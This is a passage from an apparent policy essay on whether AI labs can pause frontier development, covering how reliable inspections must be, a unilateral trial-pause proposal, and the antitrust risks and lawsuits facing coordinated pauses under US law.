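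The value of such an offer depends on how good the checks are. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 70% chance that a rival will keep its promise to pause. Inspectors look for secret training runs and find none. If they would catch 80% of such runs, the lab can be 92% confident that the rival has stopped. If they would catch only 20%, its confidence rises to just 74%. A lab that will accept no more than a 10% risk of being cheated would pause in the first case but not in the second.

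The tools for this are still limited, as employees of AI companies warned in their petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Evaluators and auditors can check only the labs that let them in. Anthropic admits in the appendix to its policy that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which of its promises applies.

Irving therefore doubts that a conditional pause is easier for a company to adopt than an unconditional one. Under a conditional pause, the company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies seldom do. His own proposal has some of the same difficulty, because the lab has to judge whether its pause has led others to pause. The lab can reduce this problem by setting in advance a date to resume unless rivals have publicly stopped and let inspectors confirm it.

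A short trial like this sets the lab back much less than a full pause. Suppose the follower is two months behind and makes up one month by speeding up. A six-month pause then delays the frontier by one month and leaves the lab five months behind, while a one-month pause produces the same delay and leaves the two level. If rivals stop too, the lab can extend its pause. But one month may be too short for them to decide, and rivals that expect the lab to resume soon have less reason to follow.

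### What antitrust law allows

American competition law treats a pause that labs agree on differently from one that a lab chooses alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains, a lab that pauses by itself, even under public pressure, has made no agreement, so it runs little legal risk.

If competitors agree to stop developing and selling products, a court could treat the agreement as a limit on output. Courts normally condemn such limits without considering their purpose. If the court does not treat the agreement that way, it would weigh the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but safety might not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would make buildings less safe, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence.

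Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which labs pause after a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. The scheme is legally safest if each lab decides for itself and riskiest if the labs sign a formal agreement. A middle option is for each lab to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. A court might still see that as coordination, because one lab's failed test would stop another lab's work. The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the evidence a plaintiff would need to prove an agreement.

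Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable. They say the agreement was made largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported it. Public statements on the same day are weak evidence of a deal, since US courts generally require more than similar behaviour to prove an agreement. But a successful plaintiff can recover three times the damages, so even a doubtful case may make company lawyers cautious.

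Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let labs discuss certain safety questions. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Labs later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to protect their position (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also questioned the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request a ruse.

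Labs may not need an exemption that broad. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought government guidance would help. Several suggested labs describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

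This guidance would probably be more useful for shared tests and security standards than for an agreement to stop. For now, a joint pause is legally riskier than one like Irving's, in which one lab stops publicly on its own terms and its rivals decide separately what to do. For a joint pause, Felstead would prefer a law that requires every frontier developer to stop when its models reach certain capabilities, because companies that obey such a law are not conspiring. As of June 2026, he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.
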